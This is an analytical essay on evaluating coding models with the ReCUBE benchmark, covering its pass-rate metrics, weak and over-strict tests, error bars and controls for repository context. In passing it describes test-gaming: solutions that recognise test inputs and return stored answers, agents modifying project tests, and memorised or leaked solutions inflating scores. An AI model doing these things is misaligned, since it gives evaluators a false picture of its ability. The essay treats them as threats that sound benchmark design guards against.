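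The finished set has 10,785 tests, or about 29 per target file. Hong and colleagues sort them into two types:

| Type | What it checks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | Behaviour that other files rely on when they use the target | 6,334 | 58.7% |
| Internal | The target file's own logic and private functions | 4,451 | 41.3% |

An external test of `load_settings` would call the function as `app.py` does and unpack two values. If `settings.py` also had a private helper that split a line at the equals sign, a test of that helper would be an internal test.

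The boundary between internal and external tests is sometimes arbitrary. One published internal test creates an OpenManus agent with a particular language model and checks that the agent keeps that model. Another file could easily rely on this behaviour, and the test would then be equally external.

### Strict and average pass rates

ReCUBE computes two scores from the test results. Let *N* be the number of target files, *Tᵢ* the number of tests for file *i*, and *Pᵢ* the number of those tests that the model's version passes.

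Strict pass rate = 100 × (number of files for which *Pᵢ* = *Tᵢ*) ÷ *N*

Average pass rate = 100 × (sum of *Pᵢ* ÷ *Tᵢ* over all files) ÷ *N*

Suppose a model rebuilds three files:

| File | Tests passed | Counts towards the strict rate | Counts towards the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 33.3% | 63.3% |

A third method would pool all the tests, which would give this model 19 passes out of 25, or 76%. Pooling favours this model because its worst file has the fewest tests. ReCUBE's average rate gives every file equal weight, so a file with 60 tests can't outweigh several files with ten tests each.

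Hong and colleagues include the average rate because each test exercises a different use of the file, so partial credit shows how much of the file works. This is reasonable, but the tests are not independent, because a single wrong import can make all of them fail and one misunderstanding can make several fail.

The average rate also weights all tests equally. File B scores 90% whether the one test it fails covers a rare special case or something every user sees, such as the line numbers that `app.py` prints.

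*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scores agents against weighted criteria. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent makes a change that an experienced engineer has requested in a large project. Each task has its own list of criteria, whose weights add up to one. If the agent fails an essential criterion, called a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 0.60. If it breaks a basic condition, called a gate, it scores zero. A typical gate is that the agent must leave the project's own tests unmodified.

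Blockers lowered the scores of 7.8% of the 3,495 runs, and gates set another 2.3% to zero. These rules lowered the score of the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3.7 points but did not change the ranking. Partial credit mattered more because it helped distinguish the weakest models. The four weakest earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, too few to tell them apart well. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

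### Why models pass more internal tests

All eight models in ReCUBE's static setting did better on internal tests than on external ones. The gap averaged 9.55 percentage points in the strict pass rate and 6.6 in the average pass rate. GPT-5, for example, had a strict pass rate of 45.65% on internal tests and 35.37% on external ones. Its average pass rate was 63.74% on internal tests and 57.24% on external ones.

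Hong and colleagues conclude that self-contained code is easier to rebuild than code that has to work with other files. The strict rates are weak evidence for this because a file must pass all its tests, and files have more external tests than internal ones. All eight models' strict rates correspond to whole numbers of files out of 311 for external tests and 333 for internal tests, which suggests about 20 external or 13 internal tests for each file that has any. If every test had an independent 97% chance of passing, a file would pass all 20 external tests 54% of the time and all 13 internal tests 67% of the time, a 13-point gap with no difference in difficulty. Tests of the same file tend to pass or fail together, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

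The number of tests does not explain the gap in average rates, because a model that passes 97% of tests has an expected average rate of 97% whether a file has 13 tests or 20. So the 6.6-point gap is better evidence that external tests are harder to pass.

However, the two rates cover different files. GPT-5's overall strict rate was 37.57%, higher than its 35.37% on external tests alone. This would be impossible on a single set of files, because a file that passes all its tests must pass all its external ones. GPT-5 passed about 136 files overall but only 110 of those with external tests, so at least 26 of its successes came from the 55 files without them, a strict rate of at least 47% on those files. These 55 files appear to be easier, and they count only towards the internal scores.

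At least 278 files have both internal and external tests. Comparing a model's results on the two for just those files would show how much of the gap remains.

Even a real gap would not directly measure the use of cross-file context, because the labels describe which code relies on the tested behaviour, not which files a model needs to read to implement it correctly. For instance, the test that an OpenManus agent cleans up its sandbox counts as internal, but the sandbox client is defined in another file.

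Qwen3-Coder's average rate on external tests in the agentic setting also looks suspicious. It is listed as 21.86%, which is 12.58 points lower than in the static setting, although the model's overall and internal average rates both rose. Its strict rate on external tests in the static setting is the same 21.86%, so the drop is probably a copying error rather than a sign that searching made the model worse at integration.

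### Tests that reject correct code

Hong and colleagues told Claude Code to make its tests "sensitive to implementation details". This instruction guards against easy passes, but it also encourages tests that reject correct code written differently.

Working code can fail a test even when the repository determines everything the missing code should do. Suppose a test of `load_settings` temporarily replaces Python's `open` function with a fake that supplies three lines of text. The original code calls `open`, so it passes. Another version might read the file with `Path(path).read_text()`, from Python's standard library. It would return the same result with a real settings file, but in the test it would bypass the fake, look for a file that does not exist and fail.

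*RepoMasterEval* includes a test for a function that looks up an item in a database and adds it if it is missing. The test replaces the database's lookup and add functions with fakes and requires the code to call each exactly once. A version that looked the item up again after adding it, as a precaution, would fail despite returning the right item.

A test is too strict if it rejects a valid program that differs from the original in ways the specification leaves open. Running the tests on the original code can't expose this fault, because a test modelled on the original will always accept it. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier research on tests written by language models, most of which validated the tests against only one correct program. It also scores tests on other valid programs that differ in these ways.

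ReCUBE's external tests should be less prone to this fault than its internal ones, because a caller usually depends on what a function returns, not how it works. Separate error rates for the two types would be useful, because if reviewers found many overly strict internal tests, the true gap between internal and external performance would be wider than reported.

### Tests that accept wrong code

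ReCUBE also has the opposite fault. Hong and colleagues print part of a test file for utility code in the Second-Me project as an example of external tests. Two of the tests, `test_utility_functions` and `test_helper_methods`, contain only the check `assert True`, which can never fail. A loop then creates 20 more tests that do nothing. None of the 22 tests calls the code the model has to rebuild.

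These tests raise both pass rates without measuring anything. They passed on the reference implementation, as the procedure required, and the manual check evidently didn't remove them.

One example does not show how common such tests are, but the scores give a rough upper limit. Every model passes a task whose tests can never fail, and Claude 3 Haiku passed only 18.66% of the tasks, so at most about 19% of tasks can have only such tests. The true share is probably much lower, since the model must have passed some tasks whose tests can fail.

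A benchmark builder could find most empty tests by restoring the masked file's imports and running the test suite while the function bodies are still missing. Any test that passes is not checking the missing code. Without the imports, many masked files would not load, so even an empty test can fail if its test file tries to import the masked file.

Meaningful tests can also miss mistakes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 unit tests written by four language models. About a fifth did not run successfully. The rest mostly tested normal inputs and often did not check unusual values or errors, even for simple functions. ReCUBE removes broken tests by requiring tests to pass on the original code, and its instructions call for unusual cases. But its procedure cannot detect when an important case is missing.

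Tests written by people have the same weakness. In OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks were flawed mainly because their tests checked too little. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. They looked for relevant code that the tests never ran, and wrote plausible but incorrect fixes to see whether the tests would reject them. Among the 30 best agents' fixes that had passed the old tests, about one in five failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

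### Running the tests on altered code

Mutation testing measures how well tests catch mistakes. A program makes many copies of the correct code, called mutants, each with one small error, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

One mutant of `load_settings` might count lines from zero instead of one. A test that expects a warning for line 3 would kill it. Another might omit the code that strips spaces from a setting's name. It would survive if every settings file in the tests were written without spaces, as in `theme=dark`. The builder would then know to add a test with spaces.

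Wu and colleagues applied this method to RepoMasterEval in 2024. The six projects already had 1,105 tests, which killed 73.6% of the mutants in Python and 58% in TypeScript. Language models and human developers then wrote 186 more tests for the surviving mutants, which raised the scores to 84.5% and 68.2%. Many of the gaps involved comparisons at the edge of a range, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and statements that could be removed without making any test fail.

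Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, rose from 71% to 72% in Python and stayed the same in TypeScript. A test can run a line without checking what it does, so high coverage is weak evidence that the tests catch errors.

All ten models scored 1.9 to 6.9 points lower with the extra tests. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the best model in both languages, fell from 50.43% to 44.87% in Python. The order of the models stayed the same apart from one tie. Weak tests can therefore inflate scores without changing the ranking, but the results from Yu and colleagues show that the ranking can also change.

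Mutation testing can't show whether ReCUBE's tests are too strict, because it only measures how often they reject altered code. A test that compared the model's file with the original character by character would kill every mutant, but it would also reject correct code written differently. A benchmark builder therefore also needs to check that the tests accept correct code that differs from the original.

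Vrdoljak and colleagues run both kinds of code through ExpertCrowd-SWE's graders. Applied to `load_settings`, their checks would look like this:

| Version of the code | Example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The original function | Full marks |
| Untouched | The placeholder that raises an error | Zero |
| Inert | The placeholder with a comment added | Zero |
| Alternative | A correct version that reads the whole file at once | Pass |
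| Lazy | A version that always returns an empty dictionary and an empty list | Low score |
| Adversarial | A version that recognises the test's input and returns a stored answer | Fail |

All 100 tasks must have reference, untouched and inert versions. In addition, 35 tasks have alternative solutions, 42 have lazy ones and 30 have adversarial ones. A senior engineer also reviewed each task, including sample runs by leading models. The graders mostly test behaviour through a project's public interface, so they are less likely to reject an unusual but correct solution.

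These checks are much stronger than running the original code alone, but they can still be wrong. In 65 tasks, the grader has never been tested on a prepared alternative solution, and one or two alternatives can't represent every correct approach. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge review a sample of real runs and to publish how often the judge disagrees with the graders.

ReCUBE could adopt the same method with fairly little work. The untouched version already exists for every task. For alternative solutions, ReCUBE could collect model-written files that fail only one or two tests and have programmers decide whether each failure is a real mistake. Programmers would also need to spot-check files that pass every test for errors the tests missed.

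### How precise the scores are

Even perfect tests would leave some uncertainty, because ReCUBE's 366 files are only a sample of the files that its builders could have chosen. The standard error estimates how far a score would typically move with a different sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for tasks that a model either passes or fails, where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks:

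Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of GPT-5's strict rate is √(0.3757 × 0.6243 ÷ 366), or about 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from roughly 33% to 43%.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but ReCUBE's are not, because tasks from the same subset share nearly all of their context. A model that understands one project's conventions will probably do better on many of that project's files. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for similar results within a group. On three existing benchmarks, the clustered standard error was between 1.1 and 3 times as large as the simple version.

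Hong and colleagues do not report standard errors. If each repository has *m* tasks and their results have a correlation of *r*, the standard error is √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) times what it would be if the tasks were independent. ReCUBE has about 18 tasks per repository, so a modest correlation of 0.1, for example, would multiply the standard error by about 1.65, from 2.5 points to 4.2. The 95% interval for GPT-5 would then run from about 29% to 46%. The true increase could be larger, since a few repositories supply a large share of the tasks.

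A difference between two scores is even more uncertain than a single score, because both scores vary. The table applies the simple formula to several of ReCUBE's reported differences, then adds the same correction for related tasks. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be at least about twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real.

| Comparison of strict pass rates | Difference (points) | Simple standard error | With a correlation of 0.1 |
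|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude 3 Haiku | 18.9 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini as an agent, with and without the toolkit | 7.6 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Devstral without and with written reasoning | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini with one prompt and as an agent | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Only GPT-5's lead over Claude 3 Haiku is clear under both estimates. The toolkit's gain barely passes with the simple formula and falls short with the correction. The other four differences are uncertain under both, as is the order of GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Coder and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all scored between 25% and 26%.

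This uncertainty is separate from the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. That variation probably does not explain the toolkit's gain, but the gain might be smaller on other projects. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak and colleagues ran every task five times and measured both sources of error. The 95% margins were 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points from random variation between runs.

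Repeating the runs therefore helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, answering each question twice reduces the total variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering it four times reduces it by half. More repetitions can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier, because this can change a model's behaviour and even increase the variation between questions.

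### Comparing two models task by task

The standard errors in the table are probably too large in one respect, because they were calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of tasks. ReCUBE's models all attempted the same ones. A paired comparison takes the difference between two models on each task and averages those differences. A file that both models pass or both fail adds nothing to the difference, so the overall difficulty of the sample matters much less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

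For pass-or-fail results, everything depends on the tasks where the models disagree. GPT-5 solved about 15 more tasks than GPT-5 Mini, and many different patterns could produce that total. Here are two invented ones:

| Only GPT-5 solved | Only GPT-5 Mini solved | Difference (points) | Paired standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks | 10 tasks | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 55 tasks | 40 tasks | 4.1 | 2.7 |

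GPT-5's lead is probably real in the first case, where it is about two and a half times its standard error, but could easily be due to chance in the second, where it is only about one and a half times. The overall scores are identical in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell them apart. Related tasks also increase the uncertainty of a paired comparison, and Miller gives a clustered formula to account for this.

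On ExpertCrowd-SWE, pairing helped distinguish two models whose separate 95% intervals overlap. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%. The paired interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so Claude Fable 5.1 is very probably better on tasks of this kind. Pairing did not separate the top two models. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the interval runs from 1.4 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 9.7 in Claude Opus 5.5's.

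## Separating the use of context from general coding skill

Even with good tests and small error bars, a score doesn't show how much the repository helped the model. GPT-5 rebuilt 37.57% of ReCUBE's files with the whole project in its prompt. Most of that score would reflect general skill if the model could have rebuilt 30% from the masked files alone, but would depend on the other files if it could have rebuilt only 5%.

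### What ReCUBE's comparisons can show

ReCUBE's scores don't measure how much the repository contributed, although Hong and colleagues present the benchmark as isolating the use of repository context. All four settings either put the repository in the prompt or let an agent search it, and they never ran a model without that context.

Other parts of ReCUBE do provide some evidence. A pass on the external tests shows that the rebuilt file fits the project, but not how the model worked out what would fit.

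The caller analysis comes closer to measuring context use because it compares runs in which the same model saw different amounts of evidence. But few files remained after Hong and colleagues excluded every file on which the agent passed all or none of the tests. For moderately hard tasks, they report a correlation of 0.408 for Qwen3-Coder, with a 3.5% probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship. Those two numbers imply that the group contained about 27 files.

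A more direct test would be a no-repository control, in which the model gets the same instructions and masked file but no other source files, documentation or package descriptions. This would cost less than the main experiment because the prompts would be far shorter. A middle condition that adds back only the documentation and package descriptions would show how much the other source files help.

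ReCUBE's deleted imports would complicate the result. Without the repository, a model cannot know that `SettingsWarning` exists or that `errors.py` defines it. Many files would fail because one import line is missing, so part of the score gain from providing the repository would come from supplying that line. A benchmark builder could run another control with the original imports restored. The score gap between the two controls would show how much those lines matter, although an import of `SettingsWarning` also gives the model a clue about what the function does.

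### Context gain

Let *W* be a model's score with the repository and *N* its score in the no-repository control, both as percentages.

Context gain = *W* − *N*

Normalised context gain = (*W* − *N*) ÷ (100 − *N*)

The normalised form divides the gain by the largest gain the model could have made. Here are two invented models:

| Model | With the repository | Without it | Context gain | Normalised gain |
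|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.14 |
| B | 36% | 10% | 26 points | 0.29 |

Model A has the higher score with the repository, so a developer whose tool always supplies the repository should prefer it, but Model B's score improves much more when the repository is supplied. A benchmark that reported only the scores with the repository would rank A first and would not show this difference.

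Normalising matters most when models have very different starting scores. A model that rises from 80% to 90% gains 10 points, the same as model A, but it closes half of the remaining gap to 100%, while A closes a seventh. The formula sets the ceiling at 100%, but it is doubtful that even a perfect model could reach that score on a benchmark with indeterminate tests. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be 80%, and the normalised gains would be 0.20 for A and 0.37 for B.

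A gain from cross-file context is also a net figure, so it can hide large losses. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) reports that CodeLlama-7B completed 290 RepoBench items correctly from the current file alone and 374 with cross-file context, a net gain of 84. But the model got 143 of the original 290 wrong when it had the extra context, so it must have newly solved 227.

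Some changes of this kind happen even when the context stays the same. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 70 tasks, with identical prompts and the temperature at zero, and six results changed. A careful experiment would therefore run each condition more than once and report gains and losses separately.

### Measured gains on single functions

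Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran an early control of this kind in *EvoCodeBench*, a benchmark of 275 functions from 25 Python repositories. Each function comes with a signature and a written requirement. They tested models that are now long out of date, giving them no further context, the code above the missing function, or the code above and below it.

| Model | No context | Code above | Code above and below |
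|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.27% | 17.45% | 20.73% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 6.91% | 14.18% | 19.64% |
| StarCoder 2 15B | 6.18% | 13.45% | 14.91% |
| Gemma 7B | 6.18% | 10.55% | – |

GPT-4 went from 20 functions to 57, a gain of 13.5 points. One task was to write a function that empties a project's cache folders. Without context, GPT-4 invented a field that held their location. When it was given the code above the function, its input included the file's existing functions for finding those folders.

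All of this context came from the function's own file, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of cross-file context. Li and colleagues limited the context to one file because the average repository in their survey had 1.1 million tokens, far more than GPT-4 could read.

Missing project names also explain only part of the low scores without context. About 27% of the functions (74) use no other code from their project, yet GPT-4 failed at least 54 of these without context, since it solved only 20 functions in total. The surrounding code may have helped by making the requirement clearer, as the function's own file did on MRG-Bench.

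Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Call Chain-Aware Multi-View Context*, drew on whole repositories. Their method, RepoScope, retrieves the function's callers, project code that the function will probably need to call, similar functions, and similar fragments of code. In the control, the model saw about 90 tokens, roughly a signature and a docstring. These are the pass rates on 1,742 functions from DevEval, with the gains worked out from them:

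| Model | Control | With RepoScope | Context gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.71% | 41.56% | 29.9 points | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.40% | 35.82% | 23.4 points | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.56% | 30.02% | 19.5 points | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.69% | 26.18% | 18.5 points | 0.20 |

Most of each model's final score depended on the retrieved code. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same without it and nearly six points apart with it, so the gap here seems to come from how well they use context. The order was reversed on 207 functions from another benchmark, CoderEval, where DeepSeek-V3 gained 31.4 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 29.0.

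The retrieved code could come from the function's own file as well as from other files, so these gains, like the same-file gains that Yang and colleagues measured, are poor predictors of gains on ReCUBE.

### Removing one kind of context at a time

A total gain does not show which evidence a model used. Liu and colleagues therefore removed each of RepoScope's four kinds of context in turn and ran the CoderEval functions again:

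| What they removed | Claude 3.5 Haiku | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.07% | 59.42% |
| Callers | 52.66% | 55.56% |
| Code the function might call | 51.20% | 55.07% |
| Similar functions | 52.17% | 52.66% |
| Similar fragments | 51.20% | 57.00% |
| All four | 26.09% | 28.02% |

Removing any of the four kinds of context lowered both models' scores. When the callers were removed, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell by five functions and DeepSeek-V3's by eight. The differences between the four kinds are too small, and too inconsistent between the models, to rank them.

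Removing the four kinds of context one at a time lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by a total of about 17 points, but removing all context at once lowered it by 31. This is probably because the kinds overlap. If a caller and a similar function both show that the result should be a pair, a model can still get this right without one of them. Removing one kind at a time therefore tends to understate how much a model used it. RepoScope also lets the remaining kinds fill some of the freed space in the prompt, which further reduces the measured loss.

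How the context is presented also affects results. *In Line with Context* describes a method that inlines a draft of the function into its callers, so that the model receives the two together. With DeepSeek-V3 on DevEval, skipping the inlining hurt performance about as much as removing the callers altogether. A small loss from removing callers could therefore mean that the model had trouble using them in the form it received.

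### Counting the project code that a model calls

Another approach is to look for signs of use in the answer itself. Hai, Nguyen and Bui (2024), in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, introduced a benchmark called RepoExec, with 355 Python functions and automatically generated tests. The prompt contains the project code that the original function used, so the model does not have to find it. They measure how much of that code the model's version uses:

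Dependency invocation rate = (number of supplied items that the model's code uses) ÷ (number of supplied items)

For `load_settings`, the only supplied item would be `SettingsWarning`. A version that creates these warnings with the wrong line numbers has a rate of 1 but fails its tests. The rate is 0 for a version that defines its own class, `BadLine`, with the same two attributes, even though `app.py` works with that version.

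Real models show the same split between using project code and passing tests. Hai and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that added explicit instructions:

| Model | Prompt | Pass rate | Dependency invocation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plain | 42.57% | 70.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | With instructions | 39.71% | 53.78% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 37.14% | 81.43% |
| GPT-4o | With instructions | 38.00% | 68.15% |
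| GPT-4o mini | Plain | 30.29% | 74.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | With instructions | 32.29% | 53.34% |

With instructions, GPT-4o mini used far less of the supplied code but passed slightly more often. Further training raised the invocation rate of StarCoder, an older model, by 11 points and its pass rate by just over one point.

Hai and colleagues found that models without instruction training often rewrote functions that were already in the prompt. Such code can pass every test, but it leaves the project with two copies to maintain. It is also ambiguous evidence about context use, because the model may have ignored the original function or copied its idea. *Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that looks more like the model ignoring the context. The prompt contained the project's own hashing function,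 `_hash_naive`, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a different formula.

RepoExec also varies how much of each supplied item the model sees. CodeLlama-34B passed 40.93% with the full code, 39.80% with only the signature, and 35.92% with the signature and docstring. Oddly, adding docstrings to the signatures lowered the score. Hai and colleagues suspect that the model treated functions with a description and no body as examples to imitate.

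Even the smallest of these conditions lists the exact functions to call, so none of them is a control without repository context. Only 22.8% of the problems involve code from another file, so RepoExec mostly measures how models use code they are given from the same file.

### Changing one piece of context

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a much more thorough set of controls in *A.S.E 2.0*. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on publicly recorded security flaws in 51 projects. They removed the flawed region of a file, usually about ten lines, and asked six models to write it again from a description that does not mention security. They then tested whether the code worked and ran a real attack to check whether it was safe.

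The control keeps the rest of the target file and supplies nothing else, so most of the comparisons isolate cross-file context. Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods of building that context, 11 designed for working code and two for secure code, along with several further controls. Some of the results:

| Context added to the target file | Average tokens | Code works | Code works and resists the attack |
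|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.9% | 12.6% |
| As much of the repository as fits | 118,000 | 60.9% | 12.1% |
| Code from several retrieval strategies | 7,700 | 65.1% | 14.9% |
| Code that Claude Code selected | 7,200 | 63.8% | 16.3% |
| Paths from untrusted input to sensitive operations | 4,100 | 61.2% | 18.1% |
| Code that experts had marked as relevant to security | 2,700 | 62.3% | 24.8% |

Models wrote working code more than half the time without seeing any other file. The best method raised the score by only 8.2 points, to 65.1%, and five of the 11 general methods lowered it slightly. A reader who saw only the 65.1% could easily give the repository far too much credit.

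Security depended much more on context. Including the code that experts had marked almost doubled the rate of safe solutions, while including 118,000 tokens of ordinary repository code did not improve it. In one task, for example, the missing code read the dimensions of a GIF image, and an image with zero width could crash the program. The project's code for reading other image formats already rejected such images. GPT-5.4 wrote unsafe code in every run with four contexts that lacked this check. When the context included the check from the code for another format, the model reproduced it every time.

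Yu and colleagues then changed single elements and left the rest of the prompt alone. They worked mainly from the experts' selection:

| Change to the context | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove one kind of protective code | Safe solutions fell by 3.9 to 8.1 points |
| Replace it with irrelevant code of equal length | Safe solutions fell by 3.6 to 7.7 points |
| Add one unsafe example from the project | Working but unsafe solutions rose by 6.3 points |
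| Add irrelevant code of equal length instead | Working but unsafe solutions rose by 0.6 points |
| Give the protective code a neutral name | Safe solutions fell by 3.1 points |

The replacements with irrelevant code make this convincing. Shortening or rearranging a prompt might change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the missing fact, but the replacements kept length and position fixed, and nearly all of the effect remained.

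The study also measured how often agents see relevant code without using it, which ReCUBE's caller coverage cannot detect. Agents wrote safe solutions in 34.5% of the runs where they saw and used the relevant protective code, and in 12.7% of the runs where they never saw it. In 41% of the runs where they saw the code, they did not use it, and they wrote safe solutions in only 15.8% of those.

### Swapping what the caller expects

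An edit can be even more informative if it changes the correct answer. In the invented project, a builder could reverse the two names in the line of `app.py` that calls `load_settings`:

```python
# app.py (edited)
from settings import load_settings

warnings, settings = load_settings("settings.txt")
for w in warnings:
    print(w.line_number, w.text)
```

The function must now return the list of warnings before the dictionary. The builder makes the same change to the reference implementation and the tests, then gives the model both versions of the task separately:

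| Original order | Reversed order | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model followed the caller |
| Pass | Fail | The model guessed or remembered the original order |
| Fail | Pass | The model got lucky or tends to put the list first |
| Fail | Fail | The model missed the caller or made another coding error |

This is the strongest test of context use because the two prompts have the same words, length and difficulty. General coding skill is enough to write either version, but not to determine which one the project needs. Memory of the original file makes the reversed version harder. If the order of the results reliably follows the edit, the model must have used the edited line.

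Removing `app.py` would be a less clear test because, along with the order of the results, the model would lose every hint that the program has warnings, and it would have less text to search.

A model that chose the order at random would still pass both versions a quarter of the time, so a benchmark builder would need many such tasks or a fact that is harder to guess. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) used both invented facts and random values. In one experiment, models had to update code for four fictional software libraries, each with 12 requirements. Without the libraries' rules and source files, none of the 154 attempts met any requirement. With them in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. In other tasks, the correct edit depended on a random value stored in another file. When some of these values were withheld, the models failed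 at exactly the parts of the work that depended on them.

An edit also has to be consistent across the project. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the working code, and the agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when doing so led to worse code. If a README still described `load_settings` as returning the dictionary first, a model could read the edited caller and reasonably follow the README instead. The builder would have to change the README, every other caller and any visible tests.

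The swap works best in the static setting, because an agent could discover the right order from an error message without reading the caller first.

ReCUBE could adopt this test for functions that return several values, or for callers that pass arguments in a particular order. A script can make many of these edits and run the revised tests on the revised reference implementation. A person would need to check edits to less mechanical behaviour, such as what counts as a warning.

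### When added context made no difference

Some experiments have found little or no benefit from extra context. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, studied the guides that developers write for coding agents, usually in a file named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. These typically explain a project's structure, its coding style and how to run its tests. Khatri took 17 real changes from three Python projects and ran two agents under three conditions, for a total of 288 evaluated runs:

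| Condition | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole guide in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages of guidance to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The guides made no measurable difference to correctness. Khatri examined the runs that had failed only a few tests and found that the problem was usually the programming. In one case the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but applied it in the wrong place. The guides did affect how Claude Code worked. One included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and the agent then ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task, down from 3.7.

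The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Khatri estimates that a study of 17 tasks would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and that detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

More importantly, these guides only partly resemble the source files in ReCUBE. Both contain facts about a project that a model could not know in advance, but a guide gives general advice in a few hundred words, while a source file specifies details such as the order of two return values. The agents could also read all the source code in every condition, so the experiment measured only what a guide adds when the agent already has the repository. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that guides written by language models mostly repeated a project's existing documentation. These results are a reason to expect little benefit from the README files in ReCUBE's prompts,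 but they provide almost no evidence about whether the callers help.

Sam-Bodden's main experiment is a more direct challenge because it varied how much source code the model received. Its 70 bug-fixing tasks each required changes to at least two files, and Sam-Bodden always gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the exact code it had to change. The model solved 25 tasks when he deleted the rest of the code in those files, 23 when he reduced the rest to outlines and signatures, and 19 when he left the files whole. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the surrounding code helped.

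When a model fixes a bug, the faulty code still shows most of the names, inputs and return values that the fix needs. Masking a file removes much of that evidence, a difference that probably matters when separating the use of context from general coding skill.

Another of Sam-Bodden's experiments shows how much the missing code can matter. He wrote 45 questions about the behaviour of 15 classes from three well-known Python projects, based on the classes' tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 correctly when given the source code, four when given a prose summary, and six when given signatures and docstrings, which are roughly what ReCUBE leaves in a target file.

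## Remembered and leaked solutions

A model can pass a masked-file task without working out the missing code if it memorized the original file during training (contamination) or finds a copy during the test (leakage).

Remembered and leaked solutions can both look like excellent use of context. A copy of the original `load_settings` would pass even a test for the repeated-setting error, so it could outscore code from a model that had read the whole project carefully.

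### The effect on context gain

A no-repository control does not solve the problem. Take an invented model that can work out 10% of the files without the repository and 35% with it. Suppose it can also obtain the original code for a fifth of the files, and that these are no easier or harder than the rest:

| How it obtains the original code | Without the repository | With the repository | Context gain |
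|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| From memory, in both conditions | 28% | 48% | 20 points |
| From memory, but only when other project files remind it | 10% | 48% | 38 points |
| From a copy left in the repository | 10% | 48% | 38 points |

If a model remembers the solution, the gain from repository context can look too small or too large, depending on what triggers the memory. A leaked copy of the solution in the repository makes the gain look too large.

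### ReCUBE's date filter

ReCUBE protects against contamination mainly by using recent projects. Hong and colleagues accepted only repositories created after January 2025 because that was the latest knowledge cutoff among their eight models. A knowledge cutoff is roughly the date a model's training data ends. The filter was sensible for those models, but it can fail for any model with a later cutoff.

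On 2 January 2026, Hong and colleagues searched GitHub for projects. A model trained on data up to that month could have seen nearly all of the code, and one trained on data up to mid-2025 could have seen the older projects.

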